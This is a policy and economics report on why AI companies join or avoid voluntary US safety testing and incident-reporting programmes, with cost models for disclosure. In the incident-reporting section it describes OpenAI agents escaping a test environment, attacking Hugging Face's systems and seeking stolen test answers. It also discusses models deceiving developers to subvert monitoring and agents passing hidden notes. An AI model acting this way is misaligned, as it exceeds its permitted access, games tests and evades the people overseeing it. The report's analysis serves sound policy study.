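# Why AI companies stay out of voluntary government safety programmes, and what brings them in

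## Voluntary AI safety programmes and who has joined them

A voluntary government-linked programme is one that a government runs, sponsors or receives information from, and that a company may lawfully decline to join. In artificial intelligence, most such programmes concern frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Governments want to know what those models can do and how they fail. The companies know far more about both than officials do, but few laws require them to share what they know, so governments ask them to share it voluntarily.

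Voluntary AI safety programmes mainly ask companies to allow pre-release testing and to report incidents. In pre-release testing, a government body evaluates a model before its public release, checking, for instance, whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. In incident reporting, a company tells the government about incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused harm or broke out of the limits set for it. An event that could have caused harm but did not is called a near miss.

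Take-up is the share of eligible organisations that join a programme. Depth of participation is how much a member shares, how early and in what detail. A developer that lets officials try a finished product two days before launch counts the same towards take-up as one that gives them a version without safeguards a month before launch. A government can therefore enrol every company and still learn very little.

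### The American and British testing institutes

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its core work, evaluating frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It has no permanent basis in statute. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its agreements with developers date from its time under the earlier two names.

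Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests frontier models by agreement and has no power to compel access. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The two institutes have worked together since the first American agreements, when the US institute planned to give developers feedback on the safety of their models with UK AISI's help.

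### Testing agreements from 2024 to May 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to join. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced a memorandum of understanding with each of them, under which it would receive major new models before and after their public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* also mentions joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and reduce risks. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company could stop sending models without breaking the law.

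Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This lets testers see what a model could do for someone who had defeated its protections. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

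CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The number is hard to interpret because the agreements cover assessment both before and after release, and NIST gave no breakdown by company, timing or length of access. Officials might have seen nearly everything OpenAI and Anthropic built before the public did, or they might have had a few early looks and mostly tested products that were already on sale.

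The three new signatures also came a day after reports that the White House was considering a mandatory review of models before release, as Tom's Hardware noted. Outsiders cannot tell how much that prospect influenced the companies, but it is a reason not to assume they signed purely out of willingness.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The government did not introduce the mandatory review that some officials had publicly compared to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. The draft order that reached President Trump in May ruled out such a review, but he still declined to sign it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Trump cancelled the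 signing ceremony, saying he did not want a "blocker" on the American lead over China.

He signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. The main change cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the signed order. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

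The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to build two things. One was a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities and fixes the threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides where that line falls. The other was a voluntary framework with three steps:

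1. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development crosses the threshold.
2. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

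The 30 days therefore end at the first release to outside partners, which may come well before the public launch. Press accounts, however, often describe the period as 30 days before release. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

Because the threshold is classified, a company cannot tell whether its model is covered unless officials choose to share their assessments. It has to ask them, which is already a first step towards taking part in the voluntary scheme. The scheme is also narrower than the CAISI agreements, because only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. A model with alarming capabilities in biology but only mediocre hacking ability would not be covered.

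Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. Senator Bernie Sanders, in remarks Lennett quotes, called it "voluntary" and said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and expected officials to use such orders to gain control over much more of AI. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, reported that industry still feared the voluntary system would become mandatory.

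### Meta, and the framework nobody outside has read

Three weeks after the order, the New York Times reported that the administration had been emailing Meta to urge it to submit its most capable models. By then, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to do so, according to a summary of the Times report in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta said it hoped to sign soon (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). There appears to be no public report that it has signed.

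By June 2026, five of the six developers had therefore joined. Tom's Hardware had counted five out of five in May because it left Meta off its list of major frontier laboratories. With so few companies, leaving out Meta raises the take-up rate by seventeen percentage points.

By August it was even harder to say which companies to count as members. Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but the White House official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor also noted that a company that had not been briefed would have to decide whether to opt in without having read the terms.

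At the briefing, officials told the companies that they would not test open-weight models, whose developers publish the core components for others to download and run. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* names Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron as examples. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the exemption also covers Chinese open-weight models, and describes it as a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

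Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, wrote that only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities need to consider submitting them for government review. That would probably include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, might not have to submit anything. Ramkumar's sources added that companies and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

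The company that held out in June may therefore not have been eligible in August. Because the eligibility rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company declined to join or was ineligible, and nobody can calculate take-up. xAI's case is also complicated because its May agreement with CAISI covers pre-release testing that it might not need to do under the August framework.

On 10 September the White House had still not published the framework or indicated when it might. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether one took place, which makes it harder to measure how deeply companies take part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman, its chief executive, chose to mention it, calling the process "productive". The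 Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to ask the White House to publish the framework.

The administration defends the arrangement on the grounds that flexibility encourages companies to share information. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued in August that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours, The Straits Times reported. Even if he is right about fixed rules, that would not be a reason to keep flexible ones secret.

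CAISI has stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By November it had gone months without a permanent director, according to the Associated Press. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that CAISI still has a part in the testing framework. There is no public information on what developers now give it under that framework, or how early.

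It is also unclear how free companies are to decline. Industry executives told the Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged later. They had seen the government issue a directive against Anthropic's models in June.

### The September accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. A developer should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack into systems or otherwise access them in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator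 should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that it carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to.

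The reports go to the company's own board, so a signatory could carry out all four layers faithfully without sending any model or incident report to a government office. The accord counts as a government-linked programme because the White House sponsors it, but signatories oversee themselves. In early November the administration had still not said how it would monitor the accord.

Officials met the signatories in early December, and the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum internal standards and the target date for a first board committee meeting on compliance. None of these dates has passed, so it is too early to tell whether the companies will meet them.

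The table compares the accord with the CAISI agreements and the older voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House starting in 2023.

| Company | White House commitments | CAISI testing agreement | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | August 2024, since renegotiated | Signed |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | August 2024, since renegotiated | Signed |
| Google | July 2023 | May 2026 | Signed |
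| Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2026 | Not a signatory |
| xAI | Not a signatory | May 2026 | Signed |
| Meta | July 2023 | None reported | Signed |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | None reported | Signed |

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear in every column. Meta has signed both general statements of good practice, and the only agreement it is not publicly known to have signed is the one that would give a government access to its models.

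### How far companies kept their 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments on whether they had kept them. Seven companies joined in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments covered matters such as adversarial testing of models, information sharing, public reporting and the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model).

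The commitments were often worded too vaguely to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the text. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they looked for documents that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They used an AI search tool to supplement their own reading. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they did not or if the search found nothing.

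The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Each scored at least 60%. The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure publicly visible performance, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence of what they did. A company that protected its model weights well but kept its methods secret, for good security reasons, would still score zero. Some commitments also fitted some signatories badly, because several of the companies largely do not develop models and had few weights to protect.

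The same problem is worse for information sharing with government, one of the 30 indicators, because the method can credit it only where a company has published something about it. A developer that briefed officials every month under a nondisclosure agreement would get no credit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may lack the authority to reveal what they have shared with governments. A low mark on this indicator could therefore mean that a company told officials nothing, or a great deal in confidence. The cut-off date also matters, because at the end of 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had announced testing agreements with the US institute.

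The study does establish that the White House created no mechanism for monitoring the commitments or telling the public how companies were carrying them out. Wang and colleagues proposed that each company report, six months after signing, what it had done under each heading. The 2026 accord repeats the omission, since it imposes no duty to publish audit results.

### Which incidents companies must report

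Much less exists for incidents than for testing, which has agreements and a rough count of evaluations. As far as their published terms show, none of the federal programmes gives developers a standing channel for telling the government that a model has failed. The 2023 commitments came closest, with a general promise to share information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The June order created a voluntary clearinghouse, but it handles software vulnerabilities and their patches, not the misbehaviour of AI models.

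Reporting is mandatory only at state level. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026).

All three laws use the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) goes through its four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars in damage. Those three do not apply if someone steals a model, or a developer loses control of one, and nobody gets hurt.

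The fourth category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception must both occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena try the wording on a real case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models:

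- **Deception.** The agents bypassed their restrictions and went after stolen answers to the test, which may count. They may also just have used every means available to finish the task, and public accounts do not reveal whether they tried to hide it.
- **Outside a designed evaluation.** OpenAI was testing hacking skill inside a closed environment. It had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
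- **Catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to satisfy. Nobody was injured, the financial damage was limited, and the event was a long way from the mass harm that the laws have in view.

They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report the break-in. No court has settled the point, and a state official could answer that an unreleased model that finds an unknown software flaw and attacks a stranger's network is itself evidence of greater catastrophic risk. While the law is unclear, a company whose lawyers can make a respectable case that no duty exists may treat the report as optional.

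Their other objection is that the laws require a report only once it is established that a model deceived its developer or that an event points to a larger danger. Often only an investigation can establish this, and the report would prompt that investigation. Even when a company must report, it can comply with little more than the date and a short summary.

This leaves companies to decide whether to report near misses that don't meet every condition of the fourth category, break-outs that injure nobody, and most security failures involving unreleased models. They can also withhold nearly all the detail that would let an outsider learn from any of these events. OpenAI published a summary of the Hugging Face break-in five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, but the companies chose the timing and contents of these public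 statements.

Five of the six major American developers have agreed to let government officials test their models before release, often with the safeguards off, though almost nobody outside these arrangements can judge how deep they go. But the same companies have almost no routine process for telling the government what has gone wrong. They are willing to hand over their most sensitive products, so they clearly have no blanket objection to dealing with the state, and their reluctance to report problems must have more specific causes.

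## How a company weighs whether to take part

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its AI systems has broken out of a test environment, and nobody outside the company knows. The company can report the failure to the government or keep quiet, and either choice could cost it money. A simple model of those costs helps explain why companies often keep quiet and what might lead them to report.

Staying silent has an expected cost of p(F + R), where:

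- p is the chance that the failure comes out anyway, for instance through a leak or a journalist;
- F is the penalty the company would then face;
- R is what it would lose in reputation for the failure and for having hidden it.

Reporting has an expected cost of c + qR′ + s − b, where:

- c is the effort of investigating the failure and writing it up;
- q is the chance that the report becomes public;
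- R′ is the reputational loss if it does, which is probably smaller than R because the company owned up;
- s is the expected penalty after reporting;
- b is any benefit to the company, such as technical help or official goodwill.

Here is an example with invented figures, in millions of dollars. Let p = 0.1, F = 50 and R = 50, so that silence costs 0.1 × 100 = 10. Let c = 1, q = 0.3, R′ = 40, s = 5 and b = 2, so that reporting costs 1 + 12 + 5 − 2 = 16. The company saves 6 by staying silent. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

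| Change | Cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 16 | Silence |
| q falls from 0.3 to 0.05 | 10 | 6 | Reporting |
| s falls from 5 to 0 | 10 | 11 | Silence |
| p rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 20 | 16 | Reporting |

Governments can lower q by promising confidentiality or removing identifying details from reports. They can lower s by offering a safe harbour or sending reports to a body that cannot punish companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a conditional safe harbour in which a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a smaller penalty or none, with exceptions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. Inspections, whistleblower protections and investigative journalism raise p.

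The safe harbour fails here only because of the figures chosen. If R′ were 30 instead of 40, setting s to 0 would lower the cost of reporting to 8, and the company would report. Two modest measures can also succeed together when neither would alone. With R′ at 40, combining a safe harbour with a cut in q from 0.3 to 0.25 lowers the cost of reporting to 9.

It is harder to get companies to report near misses. Suppose a break-out harmed nobody and broke no law, so that F is 0, R is 20 and p is only 0.02. The expected loss from staying silent is then 0.4, which is less than the cost of writing the report, 1. Even with perfect confidentiality and complete immunity, reporting would not be worthwhile unless the company also benefited from it. That benefit, b, is usually small because the reporting company bears the costs while its competitors and the public share most of the benefits.

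*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, concludes that voluntary systems are unlikely to get developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation, and that some mandatory disclosure will be necessary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more optimistic about voluntary systems that cover risks both companies and regulators want to reduce, or that include safe harbours or other incentives. A developer may well want the government's help if a foreign state has stolen its model weights, but it has less to gain from disclosing that its model has deceived the company's engineers.

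### Setting the penalty for companies that report

If a government promised never to punish companies that report their failures, companies might take less care to avoid them, since they could always escape the fine by reporting. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a government can get the reports without losing the deterrent if it sets the penalty for reporting equal to the expected penalty for staying silent.

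In the example, a company that doesn't report has a 10% chance of a fine of 50, so its expected fine is 5. If a company that reports is also fined 5, a careless company expects to pay the same either way, and the option to report gives it no extra reason to be careless. The government gains because it no longer has to investigate the companies that come forward. Companies that dislike risk also gain, because they replace a small chance of a large fine with a small fine they are sure to pay.

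The discount has to be very large when the chance of detection is low. If p is 0.1, the discount must be 90%, so halving the fine to 25 would bring in nobody. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often modest even when punishment is far from certain. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which reduces or waives penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations, is one attempt to offer a larger discount. The discount should also shrink as investigators gather evidence, because the company is then less likely to escape punishment.

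Their model includes fines and prison but not reputation. In the worked example, reputation keeps the company silent even though s is already 5, exactly the penalty their rule requires. The expected fines are the same whether or not the company reports, but the expected reputational loss is 12 if it reports (0.3 × 40) and 5 if it does not (0.1 × 50). The government can set the fine at any level but has no such control over how customers and investors react.

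Confidentiality can close that gap, but it also weakens the deterrent. When q falls to 0.05, a failure costs the company 6 instead of 10, so it has less reason to prevent one. The government could restore the deterrent by raising the penalty for reporting from 5 to 9, bringing the total cost of reporting back to 10. A programme that keeps reports secret can therefore punish reporters more heavily than one that publishes reports.

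The rule also depends on what companies know. Kaplow and Shavell point out that some people stay silent because they underestimate the chance or size of a penalty, or do not realise that they have broken a rule. Others know that they are unusually unlikely to be caught, so a discount based on the average chance of detection is too small to persuade them to report. Two AI developers with the same failure might face very different odds of detection if employees at one are more likely to leak.

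The scheme also has to save on administration. The government must process every report, whereas without reporting it deals only with the offenders it catches. At a detection rate of 10%, the scheme saves money only if an investigation costs more than nine times as much as processing a report. Frontier models are expensive to investigate, so AI probably meets this condition, unless the government asks for so many trivial reports that staff spend their time sorting them.

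For most AI near misses, the rule implies almost no penalty for reporting. If the law neither punishes the event nor requires a report, a company that stays silent can expect a fine close to zero, so even a small penalty for reporting is too much.

### When silence looks like bad news

In the example so far, a company that keeps quiet loses nothing unless the failure comes out. But outsiders might suspect a silent company of hiding something and treat it accordingly. The company would report the failure if this suspicion made it lose more than 6.

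*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) argues that buyers should assume the worst consistent with what a seller has disclosed. Its example is a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. If the label is blank, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more.

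Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* shows how this suspicion spreads among students whose grade averages are evenly distributed between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the rest average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better to reveal theirs, which lowers the average of the remaining students to 2.45. This continues until only the student with the lowest grades has no reason to reveal them. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI safety, governments would barely need to persuade companies to take part.

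Unravelling requires that disclosures be truthful and easy to check, and that outsiders know the company has something to disclose. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a sceptical buyer, but acknowledged that it relies on the extreme assumption that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of information. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, much as a developer might fill a launch announcement with its best benchmark results.

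Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer, which Smith sets out step by step, is that some managers have no news and cannot prove it. Investors can't tell these managers from those hiding news, so they give every silent company some benefit of the doubt.

If outsiders see even a small chance that a company has no safety score to report, many companies with low scores can benefit from staying silent. Suppose, for illustration, that scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100 and that outsiders see a 10% chance that any given company has no score. Smith's equation then gives a threshold of about 24. Companies with lower scores stay silent, and outsiders treat every silent company as if it had scored about 24. If the chance of having no score is 50%, the threshold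 rises to about 41.

AI incidents fit Dye's account well. A developer that had no serious failures last quarter cannot easily prove it, so outsiders cannot distinguish its silence from that of a developer that had three. A company that reports a failure may be the only one publicly known to have had any.

Outsiders should be able to infer more from a company's refusal of pre-release testing, because everyone knows that a frontier developer has models to test. But they can do so only if they know the company refused, and the secrecy of the August framework makes that hard to find out.

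People may also be too trusting of companies that stay silent. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information to receivers and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. The public gets very little feedback of this kind about AI companies, since it seldom learns what a silent company withheld.

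### The ratchet effect

A report can also cost a company money years later by showing the government which rules to tighten. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The standard example is Soviet planning, where a factory that beat its production target could expect a higher one the following year, so managers learned to produce less than they could. An AI company might likewise fear that officials will require stricter safeguards if it admits that its own failed, or make an expensive test compulsory if it shows that it can run one.

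Suppose a report carries a 5% chance of leading to a rule that would cost the company 100. That adds 5 to the cost of reporting. In the case where confidentiality had lowered this cost to 6, it rises to 11, and the company again chooses not to report. Confidentiality does not help, because the officials who read the report may also write the rules or advise those who do. A safe harbour does not help either if it covers only penalties for the failure itself.

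The risk that reporting a failure will lead to a new rule is easy to overstate, though. One report may barely change the odds if officials are already planning a rule or will hear about similar failures elsewhere. A new rule would also bind competitors, and could benefit a company that already complies with it. And officials who know little about how models fail may write worse rules than officials who know a lot. Still, this risk is behind industry's worry that the voluntary system will become mandatory, which surfaced again after the June order.

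### The costs of pre-release testing

Submitting a model for testing may delay a company's launch, expose its secrets or produce an unfavourable finding. The expected net loss is the loss from delay, plus the chance of a leak times the value of the secrets, plus the chance of a bad finding times the damage it would do, minus any benefits. The company compares this with the drawbacks of declining, which include official displeasure and the harm from flaws that testers might have caught.

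Delay can easily be the largest cost. If each day of delay cost a company $1 million, a figure invented for illustration, cutting the government's maximum access from 90 days to 30, as the June order did, would save the company up to $60 million. The cut would save nothing if officials could test while the company ran its own final checks, so the timing of access matters as well as its length.

The risk to trade secrets is harder to estimate. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving AI agents, says that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and cites the lack of verification under the Biological Weapons Convention as an example. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that regulators of drugs, taxes and competition routinely see confidential business information, but that economists have a less robust account of trade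 secrets than of patents and copyright. Developers therefore have no standard way to estimate what they risk by letting officials examine an unreleased model.

Unlike an incident, an unfavourable finding is unknown to the company when it agrees to be tested. The finding may be valuable, since a flaw is usually cheaper to fix before launch. But it also leaves a record, so if the company releases the model anyway and something goes wrong, it cannot claim that nobody warned it.

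Keeping the findings private reduces this risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators who work within a developer, suggests that developers may be more willing to host these evaluators if the findings stay private. But then nobody outside can judge the review, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix serious problems. The paper also suggests giving developers a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while evaluators keep control of the report.

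A company can also join a programme but share little. Much of the goodwill comes from signing, because the public can see a signed agreement. The risks of delay, leaks and bad findings come mostly from what the company hands over afterwards, which the public usually cannot see. A company that wants the goodwill without the risks will sign early, then provide models late or in a restricted form. *An Economy of AI Agents* warns that AI firms may have considerable leeway to manipulate the information they share, much as financial firms tend to game stress tests.

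### Formal models of AI developers

The model in this section uses ideas from theories about polluters, salesmen and company managers. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no formal model of an AI developer choosing whether to voluntarily report a failure or submit to testing, and no survey experiment that gave developers such a choice, though several papers come close.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) includes incident reporting in a model of how much AI vendors spend on reducing harm. In the model, vendors spend more when incidents are more likely to reach the regulator in usable form and when enforcement is stronger. A reporting duty that is narrow, widely ignored or poorly followed up achieves little. But the model covers mandatory reporting and takes the share of incidents that reaches the regulator as given, so it does not explain what share companies would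 report to a voluntary programme.

Two game-theoretical papers examine how the chance of getting caught affects developers. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models developers who see how much effort a regulator puts into detection before they decide how safely to work. Under some conditions, better detection is enough to move them from unsafe to safe development. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), media outlets monitor developers and pass what they learn to users, who decide whether to adopt the product. Both papers support the idea that the chance of getting caught matters, but the first assumes compulsory oversight, and the second concerns safe development, not the decision to confess.

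*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) comes closest to modelling the decision to join. Developers in a race can act independently or make a binding agreement to act safely, with sanctions for those who break it. Such commitments lead to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-term race the paper considers. This result depends on the sanctions, so it offers little support for arrangements without them, such as the September accord. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which a regulator can ask AI providers for public safety pledges, order audits or impose fines, but a public pledge reveals much less than an incident report.

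None of this work measures what real developers think p, q or R′ are. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, judged that a reputation for safety probably helps a company attract talent and customers. They based this partly on surveys showing public concern about AI. That concern is some reason to think R is large, but it could equally mean that R′ is large, in which case it would discourage companies from reporting.

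### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

A developer with strong safeguards has less to lose by taking part than a careless one, because it expects testing to produce few unfavourable findings. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes the same pattern in nutrition labelling, where makers of healthier products volunteer the information and makers of less healthy ones often do not. If the safest companies are the most likely to join, selection bias will make members look safer than non-members even when the programme achieves nothing.

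Imagine ten companies and a programme that has no effect. Five careful companies have two incidents a year each, and five careless ones have six. Only the careful companies join. Someone who compared the two groups might conclude that the programme had cut members' incidents by two-thirds.

Now suppose the researcher can see only the incidents that become public. Members report both of theirs, while only one in six of the non-members' incidents becomes public. Members now appear to have twice as many incidents as non-members, so the programme looks harmful even though the companies have not changed.

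Selection can also make a programme look worse in a simple comparison than it really is. Companies under close scrutiny have a high p, so they have more reason to report, and some may join because they have recently been in trouble.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the first developers to sign testing agreements with the US institute, were also among the six highest scorers on the 2023 White House commitments. Companies that take safety seriously may be quicker to join, or companies that publish a lot about safety may both score well and like to be seen signing agreements. Researchers in other industries can tell such explanations apart by following the same companies before and after they join, or by studying a rule change that affected only some companies. This is harder with AI because there are only six major American developers and most have now joined, leaving almost none to compare them with.

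## Harm to reputation from being seen to report

Reputational stigma is the standing an organisation loses with customers, investors or the public when people learn that it has reported a failure or is under review. Only the organisation that reports bears this loss, while everyone can learn from the report. If a developer reveals that its AI agents have learned to pass notes to each other through a public website, every other developer can immediately check for the same behaviour, but the headlines will name only the developer that reported it.

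Outsiders can also misread the number of reports. Suppose company A has 10 failures a year and monitors its models closely enough to find 8 of them, while company B has 30 failures and finds 3. If both report everything they find, A looks nearly three times as dangerous as B, although it fails a third as often. To correct for this, outsiders would need to know how closely each company monitors its models, and they usually don't. A could also improve its image by monitoring less. Stigma can therefore discourage companies from looking for failures, which is worse than discouraging them from reporting what they find.

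A developer that reports incidents while its rivals stay silent looks like the one with the rogue models, and its rivals look safer, whereas if all six major American developers reported, the news coverage would be about the whole industry. Each might be willing to report if it could count on the others, but none wants to go first. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a collective action problem, made worse by developers' doubts that competitors will share similar incidents. The article condenses a 2020 report by 59 authors, and two of its own twelve authors worked at OpenAI, so the argument came partly from inside the industry. The argument is based on incentives, though, and neither text measures how much reputation a company loses by reporting, or how many reports fear of that loss prevents.

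### Share prices after cyber-attacks

Some of the best measurements come from companies that hackers have attacked. An event study estimates what investors think a piece of news will cost a company by measuring how its share price moves just after the news breaks. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an event study that compared attacks from 2010 to 2015 that listed companies disclosed with attacks that companies kept quiet about and outsiders later discovered.

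| Average change in share value | Company disclosed the attack | Outsiders discovered it |
|---|---|---|
| Three days after the news | −0.3% | −1.5% |
| One month after the news | −0.72% | −3.56% |

If a company expects to lose 0.72% by disclosing an attack and 3.56% when somebody else reveals it, then at face value it gains from silence only if the chance of discovery is below about 20% (0.72 ÷ 3.56).

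However, the hidden attacks were also more severe. The researchers checked this with the companies' own damage estimates and with an index based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach. Part of the larger fall therefore reflects worse attacks, not punishment for hiding them. If disclosing one of these attacks would have caused a 2% fall, a figure invented for illustration, staying silent would have had a smaller expected loss at any chance of discovery below 56%.

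The falls in share price reflect more than damage to reputation, because investors also estimate the cost of repairs, lost business and lawsuits. The researchers suspect that most companies that stay silent do so mainly for fear of litigation, since lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. Yet they also found that companies at higher risk of litigation were more likely to disclose, which they explain by the greater legal cost of being caught hiding something.

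Their estimate of when managers disclose an attack is more useful for AI. By this estimate, managers keep the news to themselves until there is about a 40% chance that investors already believe an attack has happened. This fits Dye's account of silence, in which outsiders give a company the benefit of the doubt as long as they think it may have nothing to report. Companies that more analysts followed were also more likely to disclose, presumably because they were more likely to be found out.

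An AI developer might lose more than these companies did, because a hacked retailer is at least partly a victim, while a developer whose model breaks into somebody else's computers looks more like the culprit. But earlier studies of disclosed breaches found small losses that shrank over time, perhaps because investors got used to the news. Investors might get used to AI reports too, and then the first companies to make them would lose the most.

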